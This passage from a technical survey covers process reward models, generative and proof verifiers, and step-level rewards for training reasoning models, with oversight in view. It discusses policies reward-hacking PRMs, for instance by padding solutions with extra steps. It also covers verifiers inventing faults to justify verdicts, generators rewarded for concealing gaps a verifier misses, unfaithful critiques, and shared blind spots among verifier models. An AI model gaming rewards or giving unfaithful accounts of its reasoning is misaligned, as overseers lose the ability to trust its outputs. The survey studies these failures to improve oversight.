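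ProcessBench nevertheless remains a standard test, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* treats it as the most direct way to evaluate a PRM. In November 2026, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues reported in *GPRM* that a 14-billion-parameter PRM scored 75.8 on ProcessBench and 74.6 on PRMBench. The model judges each step using the steps after it as well as those before, because a step that looks wrong on its own may be a detour that the solution later corrects. Its PRMBench score is higher than that of every earlier model in the comparison but nine points below the human score. On ProcessBench, the comparison omits Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, whose 72-billion-parameter version had scored 78.3 almost two years earlier. The highest score there is still o1-mini's 87.9.

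The comparison on these two benchmarks includes no leading general model from 2026, so it does not show that machines have stopped improving at this task. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a rough idea of the progress. On 100 artificial arguments of seven to ten steps, GPT-4o found the first unsupported step 16% of the time and Gemini 3.1 found it 82.5% of the time. Gemini 3.1 classified steps correctly 94.1% of the time, so even a model that judges single steps well can miss the first unsupported one.

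### Where PRM800K survives

Newer models have long surpassed the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K, but researchers still use the dataset. *GPRM* draws difficult training examples from it, such as solutions whose first error comes late. The seven-billion-parameter model that Qwen trained on PRM800K still appears as a baseline in result tables in late 2026. Song and colleagues built PRMBench from correct solutions in the dataset.

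The most widely used part of PRM800K contains no step labels. Other researchers adopted OpenAI's 500 held-out MATH problems as a test set called MATH-500. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* is one of many papers to report results on it. Researchers also use it to evaluate generators that have nothing to do with process supervision, so a paper that cites OpenAI's may have used only the test set.

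The labels have one limitation that matters more now than in 2023. OpenAI's labellers stopped at the first mistake, so PRM800K has no record of what a good recovery looks like, although reasoning models recover often. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, try to make up for this with outcome labels. Their PRM estimates two probabilities for each step: α, that the step breaks reasoning that was sound, and β, that it repairs reasoning that was not. If pₜ is the chance that the solution has no unresolved error after step t, then

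pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − α) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)β.

For example, suppose p is 0.90 and the next step has α = 0.80 and β = 0.05. The chance falls to 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.185. If the step after that is likely to correct the mistake, with α = 0.02 and β = 0.90, the chance rises to about 0.91. Gan and colleagues train the intermediate values on a random fifth of PRM800K and the final value on labels for whole solutions, so the model can learn from final outcomes about repairs that no person marked. They report better results than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM in beam search and reinforcement learning, though they also started from a newer base model.

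### What an overseer would learn from the scores

ProcessBench measures whether a checker catches errors, locates them correctly and leaves sound work alone. Someone supervising an AI system's work wants to know all three, and best-of-N doesn't measure any of them directly. ProcessBench also includes solutions that reach the right answer despite a bad step, a case that outcome supervision cannot handle.

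ProcessBench's F1 score can still mislead an overseer, because 65% of the benchmark's solutions contain an error. If only 50 of 1,000 solutions did, Qwen's large PRM, at its Omni-MATH accuracies, would locate the first error in about 32 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 200 of the 950 correct solutions, and someone would have to read them all. F1 gives equal weight to accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, but how much each matters to the overseer depends on how rare errors are.

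A model can also get credit for identifying the faulty step for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that an overseer needs to know what the flaw is, because a checker that has learned only superficial signs of error may fail on harder work. Their datasets therefore include experts' notes on errors in long answers about medicine, science, programming, mathematics and the constructed language Lojban. The paper leaves open whether training on PRM800K helps in fields where reasoning does not follow such clear steps.

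The errors in ProcessBench also come from genuine attempts to solve the problems, by models that had not been trained against the PRM being tested. PRMBench includes deceptive steps, but GPT-4o wrote them on instruction, without feedback on which ones a PRM would miss. A policy in reinforcement learning gets that feedback thousands of times, so a high score on either benchmark does not guarantee that a PRM would remain reliable when used as a reward.

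ProcessBench's answer keys come from doctoral-level annotators, who needed reference solutions to mark olympiad problems. The benchmark leaves out solutions on which the annotators could not agree, so it cannot test automated checkers on work that even a group of experts cannot judge, where the case for such checkers is strongest.

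## 2024 to 2026: verifiers that explain their judgement of each step

On ProcessBench, o1-mini found errors better than any PRM, and it could work through each step in words before judging it. From 2024, researchers trained generative verifiers to do the same, writing a critique before giving a verdict. These verifiers find errors better than PRMs of the same size that only output scores, and one needed only about 1% of PRM800K's labels. They also give an overseer a stated reason for each rejection, but the reason is often wrong even when the verdict is right.

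### From a critique to a score

Suppose a bus drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. How far would it go in four hours at its average speed for the round trip? The answer is 160 km. The solution and critique below are invented.

| Step | Solution | Critique | Verdict |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | The trip takes 60/30 = 2 hours out and 60/60 = 1 hour back | Time is distance divided by speed, and both divisions are right | Correct |
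| 2 | The average speed is (30 + 60)/2 = 45 km/h | This weights the speeds equally, but the bus spends twice as long at 30 km/h. It covers 120 km in 3 hours, which is 40 km/h | Incorrect |
| 3 | In four hours it goes 45 × 4 = 180 km | The multiplication is right, but 45 km/h comes from the mistake in step 2 | Incorrect |

A scoring PRM might give these steps 0.97, 0.20 and 0.35. A reader could tell that step 2 was probably wrong, but would have to work out why.

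Ranking solutions still requires a number. The usual method is to end each critique with a yes-or-no question about correctness and use the probability that the verifier assigns to "Yes" as its next token. Researchers can also sample several critiques of the same step and average their scores:

score = (1/K) Σₖ P("Yes" | problem, solution, critique k),

where K is the number of critiques. If four critiques of step 2 give 0.02, 0.05, 0.94 and 0.03, because the third one accepts the averaging of speeds, the score is 0.26. Counting verdicts instead gives one vote in four, or 0.25. A scoring PRM gives the same number every time it reads the same text, so running it again adds nothing. Averaging has its own limit, though, since it only helps with mistakes that vary from one critique to the next.

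### Google DeepMind's Generative Verifiers

Much of this work built on the Google DeepMind paper *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained their verifier on verdicts about whole solutions, with no step labels, so it was closer to an ORM than to a PRM, but its critiques still went through solutions step by step.

Good critiques to train on were hard to get. A program can filter a model's critiques and keep those with the right verdict, but a model that guesses between yes and no will be right half the time, so many bad critiques survive. Zhang and colleagues therefore showed Gemini 1.0 Pro a reference solution with the correct final answer while it wrote the training critiques, then filtered them by verdict. The finished verifier had to work without a reference solution.

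The critiques helped catch an error in a solution to one GSM8K problem. In the problem, Tim subscribes to Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying them together. The solution used $8 as the price of the pair. A scoring verifier gave it 0.999, while the generative verifier corrected the price to $16 in its critique and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73% to 93.4% when a nine-billion-parameter verifier chose among its solutions. Accuracy rose from 28% to 44.6% on OpenAI's 500 held-out MATH problems, although the verifier had trained only on grade-school problems. A version that answered "Yes" or "No" without a critique did about as well as the scoring verifier or slightly better, so most of the full verifier's advantage came from writing critiques.

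On MATH, the generative verifier matched the scoring verifier's best-of-32 result with five solutions, 6.4 times fewer. That figure excludes the compute used for checking. By default, the generative verifier produced 32 critiques per solution, so checking five solutions took 160 critiques, compared with 32 quick scores for the scoring verifier.

### ThinkPRM, GenPRM and StepWiser

Three teams applied the idea to individual steps in 2025. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) started from open-weight reasoning models, which were unreliable judges when only prompted. Changing a few words of the instructions could move their F1 score by three or four points. Some solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

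Brief training fixed most of this. The researchers had QwQ-32B-Preview criticise solutions from PRM800K, and kept only critiques whose verdict on every step matched the human label. They collected 1,000 critiques, covering about 8,000 step labels, and used them to train a generative verifier, ThinkPRM. For comparison, they trained a scoring PRM from the same base model on 712,000 labels from PRM800K. ThinkPRM beat it by up to eight points on ProcessBench with roughly 1% of the labels. It also did better outside mathematics, by 8 points on graduate-level physics and 4.5 on programming, though these leads amount to about seven questions out of 86 and nine problems out of 200.

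Human step labels were still needed. Khalifa and colleagues trained one verifier on 65,000 critiques filtered by step labels and another on 128,000 filtered by final answers, and the second was clearly worse despite the larger training set. The base models could already reason at length about mathematics, so presumably they had less to learn from the labels, and the labels served mainly to select good examples of checking.

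*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that analyses each step in words, writes a short Python program to test it, reads the program's output and then gives its verdict. To label steps without human annotators, the team sampled 32 to 128 rollouts per step and marked a step as good if the chance of success after it was at least 80% of the chance before it. QwQ-32B wrote the training critiques, and the team discarded any solution on which its verdicts differed from the rollout labels. This left about half the solutions, giving 23,000 training examples.

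In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained the verifier itself by reinforcement learning. The verifier writes a critique of one step and receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches a label derived from 16 rollouts, and 0 otherwise. On eight high-end processors, labelling solutions to 40,000 problems took about two weeks and training the seven-billion-parameter verifier took another five days. The researchers had first taught the generator to divide its reasoning into complete thoughts, which reduced labelling time by cutting the average solution from 9.9 steps to 6.8.

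Both teams compared their seven-billion-parameter verifiers with models that gave a verdict without a critique. These are average ProcessBench scores:

| Verifier | No critique | One critique per step | Vote over eight critiques |
|--|--|--|--|
| GenPRM | 60.0 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| StepWiser | 39.7 | 61.9 | 64.1 |

With eight critiques, GenPRM beat Qwen's scoring PRM, which got 78.3 with ten times as many parameters. The two scores don't show which method is better, because GenPRM started from a model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's output.

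GenPRM was trained on the same data with and without critiques, and most of the gain came from written reasoning rather than code. A version trained to use only written reasoning scored 78.8 with eight votes, while one that used only code scored 69.6. StepWiser's comparison is less direct because the model without critiques also lacked reinforcement learning. With a slightly different labelling rule, reinforcement learning alone raised the score from 35.7 to 47.9, and adding critiques raised it to 60.5. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, critiques raised the score only from 34.3 to 36.2, so a model apparently has to reason fairly well before writing critiques helps it to judge.

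The gains in solving problems were smaller than the gains in detecting errors. Xiong and colleagues let their verifier reject steps as the generator wrote them, and the generator could retry a rejected step up to five times. This raised accuracy on the 500 MATH problems from 73.3% to 79.0%. A scoring PRM trained on the same labels reached 76.7%, or about 12 fewer problems solved than with the verifier.

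Critiques can also help a generator correct its work, which a bare score can't do. Zhao and colleagues passed GenPRM's comments on suspect steps back to two generators. After three rounds of revision, average accuracy on four mathematics tests had risen from 45.7% to 51.5%. When the generators criticised their own work, accuracy reached only 46.1%.

Writing these explanations takes much more computation than scoring every step in a single pass. ThinkPRM typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens about each solution. StepWiser may write up to 3,096 tokens per step, or about 21,000 for an average solution of 770 tokens. A developer could use that computation to sample more solutions instead, so a more accurate verifier is not always the better choice.

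### A verifier for proofs

Proofs can't be checked against an answer key, so a verifier has to judge the reasoning itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a three-part system for doing this, ten months after DeepSeek described its failed attempts with PRMs.

The first is a verifier that reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. DeepSeek took 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests, generated proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample. In training, the verifier earned

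1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the expert's score and s′ is its own, provided that it followed the required format.

With this reward alone, if the expert gave a proof 0, the verifier could earn full marks by also answering 0 and inventing a fault to justify it. To prevent this, DeepSeek added the second part, a "meta-verifier", which checks whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. It was trained on some of the verifier's critiques, which mathematicians had graded. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of its critique, so that a correct score with invented reasons earned little. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs. This improvement is less certain than it looks, because the ratings came from the same meta-verifier that had supplied the reward.

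The third part is the generator, which must write a proof and then assess it by the verifier's rules. Its reward is

R = 0.76 R_proof + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) R_meta,

where R_proof and s are both the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's score for itself, and R_meta is the rating of its self-assessment. The table shows the most it can earn in several cases, with R_meta at its maximum of 1.

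| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Highest reward |
|--|--|--|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a fault that the verifier has found always earns a higher reward than hiding it, and repairing it earns a higher reward still. DeepSeek added this reward because generators tended to declare their proofs correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. But the formula rewards agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses a gap and gives the proof 1, a generator that admits the gap and scores itself 0.5 earns at most 0.88, while one that doesn't mention the gap can earn 1.

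As the proofs improved, people found their faults harder to spot, so DeepSeek automated the labelling too. The verifier wrote many critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier voted on every critique that reported a fault. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed critiques supported, or a 1 if no reported fault was confirmed. This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that in quality checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

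For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each. It then revised the best proofs in light of their critiques for up to 16 rounds, or until one proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the results:

| Competition | Solved completely | Score |
|--|--|--|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3%, gold-medal level |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, and part of another | 73.8%, gold-medal level |
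| Putnam 2024, for American and Canadian undergraduates | 11 of 12 | 118 of 120 points |

The best human score on that Putnam was 90. The generator also usually identified the real faults in the proofs it had failed to complete.

DeepSeekMath-V2 has features of both process and outcome supervision. It gives each proof a single score and uses no step labels, but the score depends on whether the argument holds, so a proof that reaches its conclusion through two cancelling mistakes should fail. This rewards sound reasoning, as Lightman and colleagues had wanted, without dividing the proof into steps. The difficulty of defining where one step ends and the next begins was one of DeepSeek's own objections to PRMs.

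### Proof verifiers in 2026

NVIDIA followed much of this design for the 2026 IMO. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained two specialised versions of the company's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, one of them on about 415,000 examples generated by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. More than half showed how to verify a proof, and another 52,000 showed how to check a verification or self-assessment. During the competition, the system accepted a proof only if its two verifiers gave it full marks in all 16 of their judgements. The official graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, one above the threshold for gold.

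NVIDIA used DeepSeek's reward for good proofs in reinforcement learning but set the weight on honest self-assessment to zero. It reached gold-medal level without that part of the reward, which is the part most relevant to safety.

The competition also showed the weakness of voting. Both NVIDIA's verifiers and a separate panel of models that graded the proofs afterwards estimated a total of about 32 points. They had given credit to proofs of Problems 3 and 6, to which the official graders gave only one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models share. Collecting 16 judgements instead of one does not help if every judge overlooks the same gap.

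A verifier can reach the right verdict on a proof and still give a poor critique. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests both, using 888 machine-written proofs of university-level theorems in which mathematicians marked the faults. Unlike PRM800K's labellers, the mathematicians read each proof to the end, because an early error may be harmless while a later one invalidates the proof. A model then compared each verifier's critique with the mathematicians' notes, and agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

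| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Rejected with a sound explanation (%) |
|--|--|--|--|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its explanation was wrong or incomplete about a quarter of the time. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for instance by treating a conventional omission as a serious gap.

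Kong and colleagues then trained a smaller verifier and found that rewarding good explanations improved its verdicts. On 94 proofs kept out of training, it rejected 67.3% of the invalid ones when they rewarded only the verdict and 72.1% when they also rewarded the explanation. With more training data and a rule that it could accept a proof only if all eight of its critiques were favorable, it rejected 85.0% of the invalid proofs and accepted 79.4% of the valid ones. In the same test, GPT-5.5 rejected 80.0% of the invalid proofs and accepted 63.2% of the valid ones. The smaller verifier had the advantage of training on about 2,000 expert annotations of proofs for the same problems.

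### How formal proof checkers differ

Formal proof checkers such as Lean and Isabelle check proofs written in a programming language. They accept a line only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and from what the proof has already established. There are no probabilities to average, and confident wording can't affect the result, as it can with a generative verifier. In the bus example, someone would first have to define average speed as total distance divided by total time. No valid proof could then give 45 km/h.

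Checking a proof in Lean is the most complete form of step checking available, and no person has to label anything. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used it to reach silver-medal level at the 2024 IMO, and Seed-Prover used it to solve five of the six problems in 2025. Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so people still have to make sure the statement means what they intended. Most reasoning outside mathematics and software has no formal version, so Lean cannot check a judgement about a medical trial or a policy, the kind of task Ought had in mind, though a verifier can still write a critique of it.

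### Do critiques restore human oversight?

Rollout labels replaced human labels in process supervision, but written critiques might involve people again, because a person can read the stated fault and check it. That depends partly on whether the critique is faithful, meaning it gives the real basis for the verdict.

Verifiers judge better after writing critiques, so the critiques clearly affect the verdicts. But most of the training methods reward or select outputs based only on the verdict. This is especially awkward for StepWiser, which tells its verifier to look for explicit errors in a step but rewards it based on how the step changes the chance of success. A correct but unhelpful step can get a bad label, and a verifier that has learned to predict such labels may have to invent an error to justify its verdict. The critique would then read like a judgement of correctness, while the verdict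 reflected the step's effect on the chance of success.

DeepSeek's second check makes invented faults less likely. It does not establish that the verifier's explanation is faithful, since a fault can be real without being the reason for the verdict, but for many purposes an overseer mainly needs the fault to be real. A larger problem is that the check reviews only the faults the verifier reports, so it cannot catch those the verifier misses. Missed faults were common in AdvancedMathBench, and they made the estimate from NVIDIA's system at the IMO inaccurate. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that correlated errors become more of a danger as rewards rely less on independent evidence. Three models from the same family that write, check and recheck a proof provide little independent evidence.

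Critiques may improve a verifier's judgement without improving a person's. ProcessBench scores and competition results measure only the verifier's verdicts, and a fluent but mistaken critique could make a human reader less accurate. DeepSeek's experience is encouraging. Its annotators used the verifier's critiques to find possible faults in proofs, and the researchers concluded that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one unaided. They based this on their labelling work, not on a controlled comparison of people judging with and without critiques. Such a comparison would need to include proofs whose faults the verifier had missed, since a reader might stop looking after seeing a report of no faults.

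## 2025 to 2026: step rewards after outcome-based training succeeded

R1 showed that rewards for right answers could train a strong reasoning model, but each reward is a single number for a solution that may be thousands of tokens long. GRPO gives every token in a solution the same credit, so training reinforces a pointless detour as much as the idea that solved the problem. Researchers therefore kept working on step rewards, mostly with small models, and looked for designs that avoided DeepSeek's difficulties with labelling steps and reward hacking. Several designs raised accuracy, but hardly any reward a step because a person would endorse it.

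Outcome rewards have a second weakness on hard problems. GRPO learns from differences within a group of solutions, so it learns nothing when all of them fail or all succeed. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance of this in a group of G solutions is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight solutions, that is under 1% when p is 0.5 but 85% when p is 0.02. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a seven-billion-parameter model received no reward on 41.7% of MATH problems, and that this fell only to 39.3% after one pass of GRPO.

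### Token rewards from final answers

The most influential answer came from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, who found a way to train an ORM so that it also scores every token. The method uses two copies of a language model. One, the reference model π_ref, stays fixed. The other, π_φ, is the reward model, and its score for a solution y is

r(y) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)],

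where β is a constant. Training pushes this score up for solutions with right answers and down for the rest. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token:

rₜ = β log [π_φ(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)].

Each term serves as a token reward. Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit PRM because it scores steps although it learned only from final answers.

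In this example, a solution to 3(x − 4) + 2 = 11 has reached "3x −" after expanding the bracket. The probabilities are invented, and β is 0.05, the value the researchers used.

| Next token | Reference model | Reward model | Token reward |
|--|--|--|--|
| 10 (right) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.05 × ln(0.95/0.80) = +0.009 |
| 14 (wrong) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 × ln(0.02/0.10) = −0.080 |

The rewards are small, but they add up over a solution. A total of 0 corresponds to a predicted 50% chance of a correct answer, and a total of 2.2 corresponds to a predicted 90% chance.

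The running total up to token t also has a meaning. It equals

qₜ = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)],

where E is the average over all the endings that the reference model might write from that point. The proof is short. Since exp(r(y)/β) is just π_φ(y)/π_ref(y), averaging over the reference model's endings cancels π_ref for the ending and leaves the sum of π_φ's probabilities for all endings, which is 1. Only the ratio for the tokens already written remains. The running total is thus a kind of average score over possible endings. It lies between the plain average, which soft rollout labels estimate, and the best case, which hard labels estimate, and no rollouts are needed.

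This identity holds for any pair of language models, even untrained ones, so it does not guarantee that the token rewards are good. They are only as accurate as the reward model's predictions of the outcome. Like rollout labels, they can also reward a second mistake that cancels the first.

In best-of-64 selection on MATH, implicit PRMs beat Yuan and colleagues' reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, whose rollouts took about 39 times as much computation as training an ORM. Training the implicit PRMs further on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve them. Those labels also came from final answers, so this result is not evidence that human step labels would be equally redundant.

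### PRIME

An implicit PRM needs only the outcome labels that reinforcement learning already produces, so developers can keep retraining it as the policy changes. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method called PRIME that does this. The policy writes four solutions to each problem, and a program checks the results. The implicit PRM is trained on the same solutions and scores their tokens. Each token's credit combines the result of the whole solution with the sum of the token rewards from that point on, both measured against the policy's other solutions to the problem.

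Retraining the PRM was essential. A frozen PRM became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones as the policy moved away from the PRM's training data, while a PRM retrained throughout became better at it. A PRM trained beforehand on 500,000 extra solutions did worse than one that started as a copy of the initial policy.

Cui and colleagues started from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and tried PRIME with four reinforcement-learning algorithms. RLOO is a relative of GRPO that compares each solution with the average of the others, and REINFORCE is an older method that makes no such comparison. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics and programming tests after 240 updates. Before training, the model averaged 28.8%.

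| Algorithm | Outcome rewards only | With PRIME |
|--|--|--|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |

With RLOO, PRIME also needed only 40% as many updates to reach the same training reward. This somewhat overstates its advantage, since each PRIME update also runs and trains a second model. RLOO was also the most favourable algorithm for PRIME. With GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1, the gain was 1.7 points, and scores fell on two of the seven tests.

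The researchers also applied PRIME directly to base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, just as DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero directly from a base model. Accuracy rose quickly but levelled off after about 50 updates, possibly because the solutions had become less varied. R1-Zero had trained for 10,400 updates. The researchers compared the larger PRIME model with Qwen's own instruction-trained version, not with a model trained on outcome rewards alone, so the benefit of the token rewards at that size is unknown.

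Cui and colleagues wrote that PRIME "fundamentally" mitigates reward hacking. Retraining the PRM makes its mistakes harder for a policy to exploit, but does not protect against a flawed outcome check.

### Is outcome supervision inherently harder?

One reward per solution carries little information, but Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, a learner does not need vastly more solutions with outcome rewards than with step rewards. In their model, a task has H steps, each with a true reward, and the outcome is the sum of those rewards. Process supervision reveals the reward for every step, while outcome supervision reveals only the sum.

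Their method for outcome data is to search a set of candidate reward functions, R, for the one whose step rewards best add up to the observed totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards and runs any algorithm designed for process supervision. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in judging a policy π is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n),

where n is the number of recorded attempts. C measures coverage, meaning how much more often π takes any particular step in any particular situation than the policy that produced the data.

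Surprisingly, C concerns single steps. Errors in the estimated rewards can cancel within the recorded attempts, for example +0.3 on one step and −0.3 on another, and a new policy might combine steps so that they no longer cancel. Earlier analyses therefore required the data to cover whole sequences of steps. Suppose the data came from choosing at random between two options at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first. Each of its steps is then twice as common as in the data, but its complete sequence is about a million times as common. Jia and colleagues showed that only the factor of two matters, apart from the dependence on H. An estimate that fits the totals can't be badly wrong around any situation that comes up often, because the error would show up in the totals of attempts that take different routes into and out of that situation.

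The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The data is a fixed set of attempts, collected in advance.
- It covers the steps that any policy under consideration might take. A refined version requires this only for the best policy.
- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- The outcome is the sum of the same step rewards that process supervision would reveal.

Coverage is a problem for language models because a model's state at each token is the entire text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step coverage then amounts to coverage of whole solutions, so C can become enormous. Process supervision does no better in the worst case, so it remains comparable to outcome supervision, but neither has a useful guarantee.

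The last assumption excludes the case that motivated process supervision. When two mistakes cancel out, a human labeller marks a bad step but the final answer is still correct, so the outcome is not the sum of the step labels. More outcome data cannot reveal these mistakes. The theorem is therefore about how efficiently a policy learns to get results, not whether its reasoning is sound.

The result also concerns only the amount of data needed, and does not show that searching over reward functions is feasible for a large network. The factor H^(3/2) can also greatly increase the data needed in practice. Keeping the bound constant as a task grows from 10 steps to 100 takes 1,000 times as many attempts. Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of process supervision in experiments probably reflects the limits of current algorithms. PRIME's faster learning is compatible with that conclusion.

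They also proved a result that supports the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues. Rewarding each step by how much it changes some policy's expected success leads to the same best policy as the true reward, but rewarding it by the expected success itself can lead to a worse one.

### VeriGate: a PRM only when all answers are wrong

VeriGate limits how often a policy can exploit a PRM. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training uses ordinary GRPO. If every answer is wrong, a PRM scores the steps, and each step is credited with the sum of the scores from that step to the end, relative to the group average. Agrawal and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models this way, using Qwen's seven-billion-parameter PRM. The table shows plain averages of their results on six mathematics tests.

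| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|--|--|--|
| GRPO, right answers only | 24.8 | 42.0 |
| Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO | 26.6 | – |
| PRM score replaces the answer check | 10.0 | 40.9 |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7 | – |
| VeriGate | 27.8 | 43.6 |

The gains over GRPO are 3.0 and 1.6 points. The abstract's figures of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains, which look large where scores are low. For instance, the larger model's rise from 6.67% to 10% on the AIME is one more problem solved out of 30. Dr. GRPO, which uses no step rewards, produced more than half of the gain on the smaller model.

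The gate itself made a larger difference. Without it, the small model did worse than with no PRM. Training only on the PRM's scores led to reward hacking. The resulting solutions averaged 0.51 under the PRM used in training but 0.03 under Math-Shepherd. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 and 0.14, though both policies answered correctly less than 2% of the time in that comparison.

Agrawal and colleagues proved that a policy gains nothing by raising or rescaling all the credits in a group equally. But padding one solution with extra positively scored steps raises its credit relative to the others, so the proof does not rule out this behaviour, which Gao and colleagues saw in 2024. The gate also turns on the PRM for the hardest problems, where its scores agree least with correctness according to the researchers' own measurements.

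*P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fallback for reading comprehension and medical questions. The policy first writes a reference solution after being shown the answer. If all its own attempts then fail, it earns credit for each step that makes the rest of the reference solution more probable. Later steps count for more, so the policy can still recover from an early mistake.

### PRMs without labels or answers

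*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes a way to train a PRM without step labels or an answer key. A general model with 14 billion parameters reads a solution that has a plus sign after each step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error. Multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to those signs gives a score for that error position. If it gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 after three steps, a first error in step 2 scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and "no error" scores 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.16. The model scores many solutions in one long text, so that earlier ones act as examples for later ones. The PRM then learns to predict the error positions with the best joint score.

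The PRM was trained on solutions from PRM800K, without the human labels. On ProcessBench, it scored up to 15 points higher than the same model judging solutions one at a time. When used as a reward, it raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 4% over training on right answers. Policies still hacked it, but less often and less severely than they did a PRM trained on the true labels.

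This PRM is closer in aim to OpenAI's than PRIME's is, because it tries to predict whether a step is correct, not where it leads. But the standard of correctness comes from the model's own judgements, and agreement among them is weaker evidence than a check against anything outside the model. Early on, the joint score could also be spuriously high when every solution got the same error position, and the researchers had to correct for this.

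### Progress signals for agents

Step labels are even harder to get for agents that browse websites or handle customer requests. Rollouts require returning to the same point many times, which is impossible once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file. The derivation behind implicit PRMs also doesn't hold for these agents, because it assumes that only the model's own tokens determine what comes next, and an agent gets unpredictable replies from users and tools.

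*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that a slightly different reading still holds. If the policy trained with reinforcement learning is optimal, β times the log-ratio of an action's probabilities after and before that training equals the action's advantage. The advantage is how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average in that situation, and it can be computed from the two versions of the model without a reward model.

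The researchers used this score to choose among eight attempts at a task, to predict failures and to find the step where a group of agents went wrong. Across five benchmarks and four model families, it generally did better than purpose-built reward models. However, they chose the best way of combining token scores separately for each task, which favours their method. Real policies are not optimal, and few developers release the intermediate versions that would make the best comparison. Oh and colleagues tested the score only for judging finished attempts. For training, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the implicit PRM to learn from pairs of attempts, which requires only a judgement of which attempt went better.

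Like a rollout label, the score would count tampering with tests as progress if the training had rewarded it.

### Process, outcome and mixed rewards compared

Palandye and colleagues made the most direct comparison, on a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. They trained it on GSM8K with GRPO and changed only the reward. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps whose calculations matched those in GSM8K's worked solution, with a penalty if the model wrote many more steps than that solution has. They judged whether the reasoning was valid on 45 questions.

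| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Valid reasoning (%) |
|--|--|--|
| Process only | 63.7 | 22 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1 | 60 |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4 | – |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3 | – |
| Outcome only | 53.8 | 40 |

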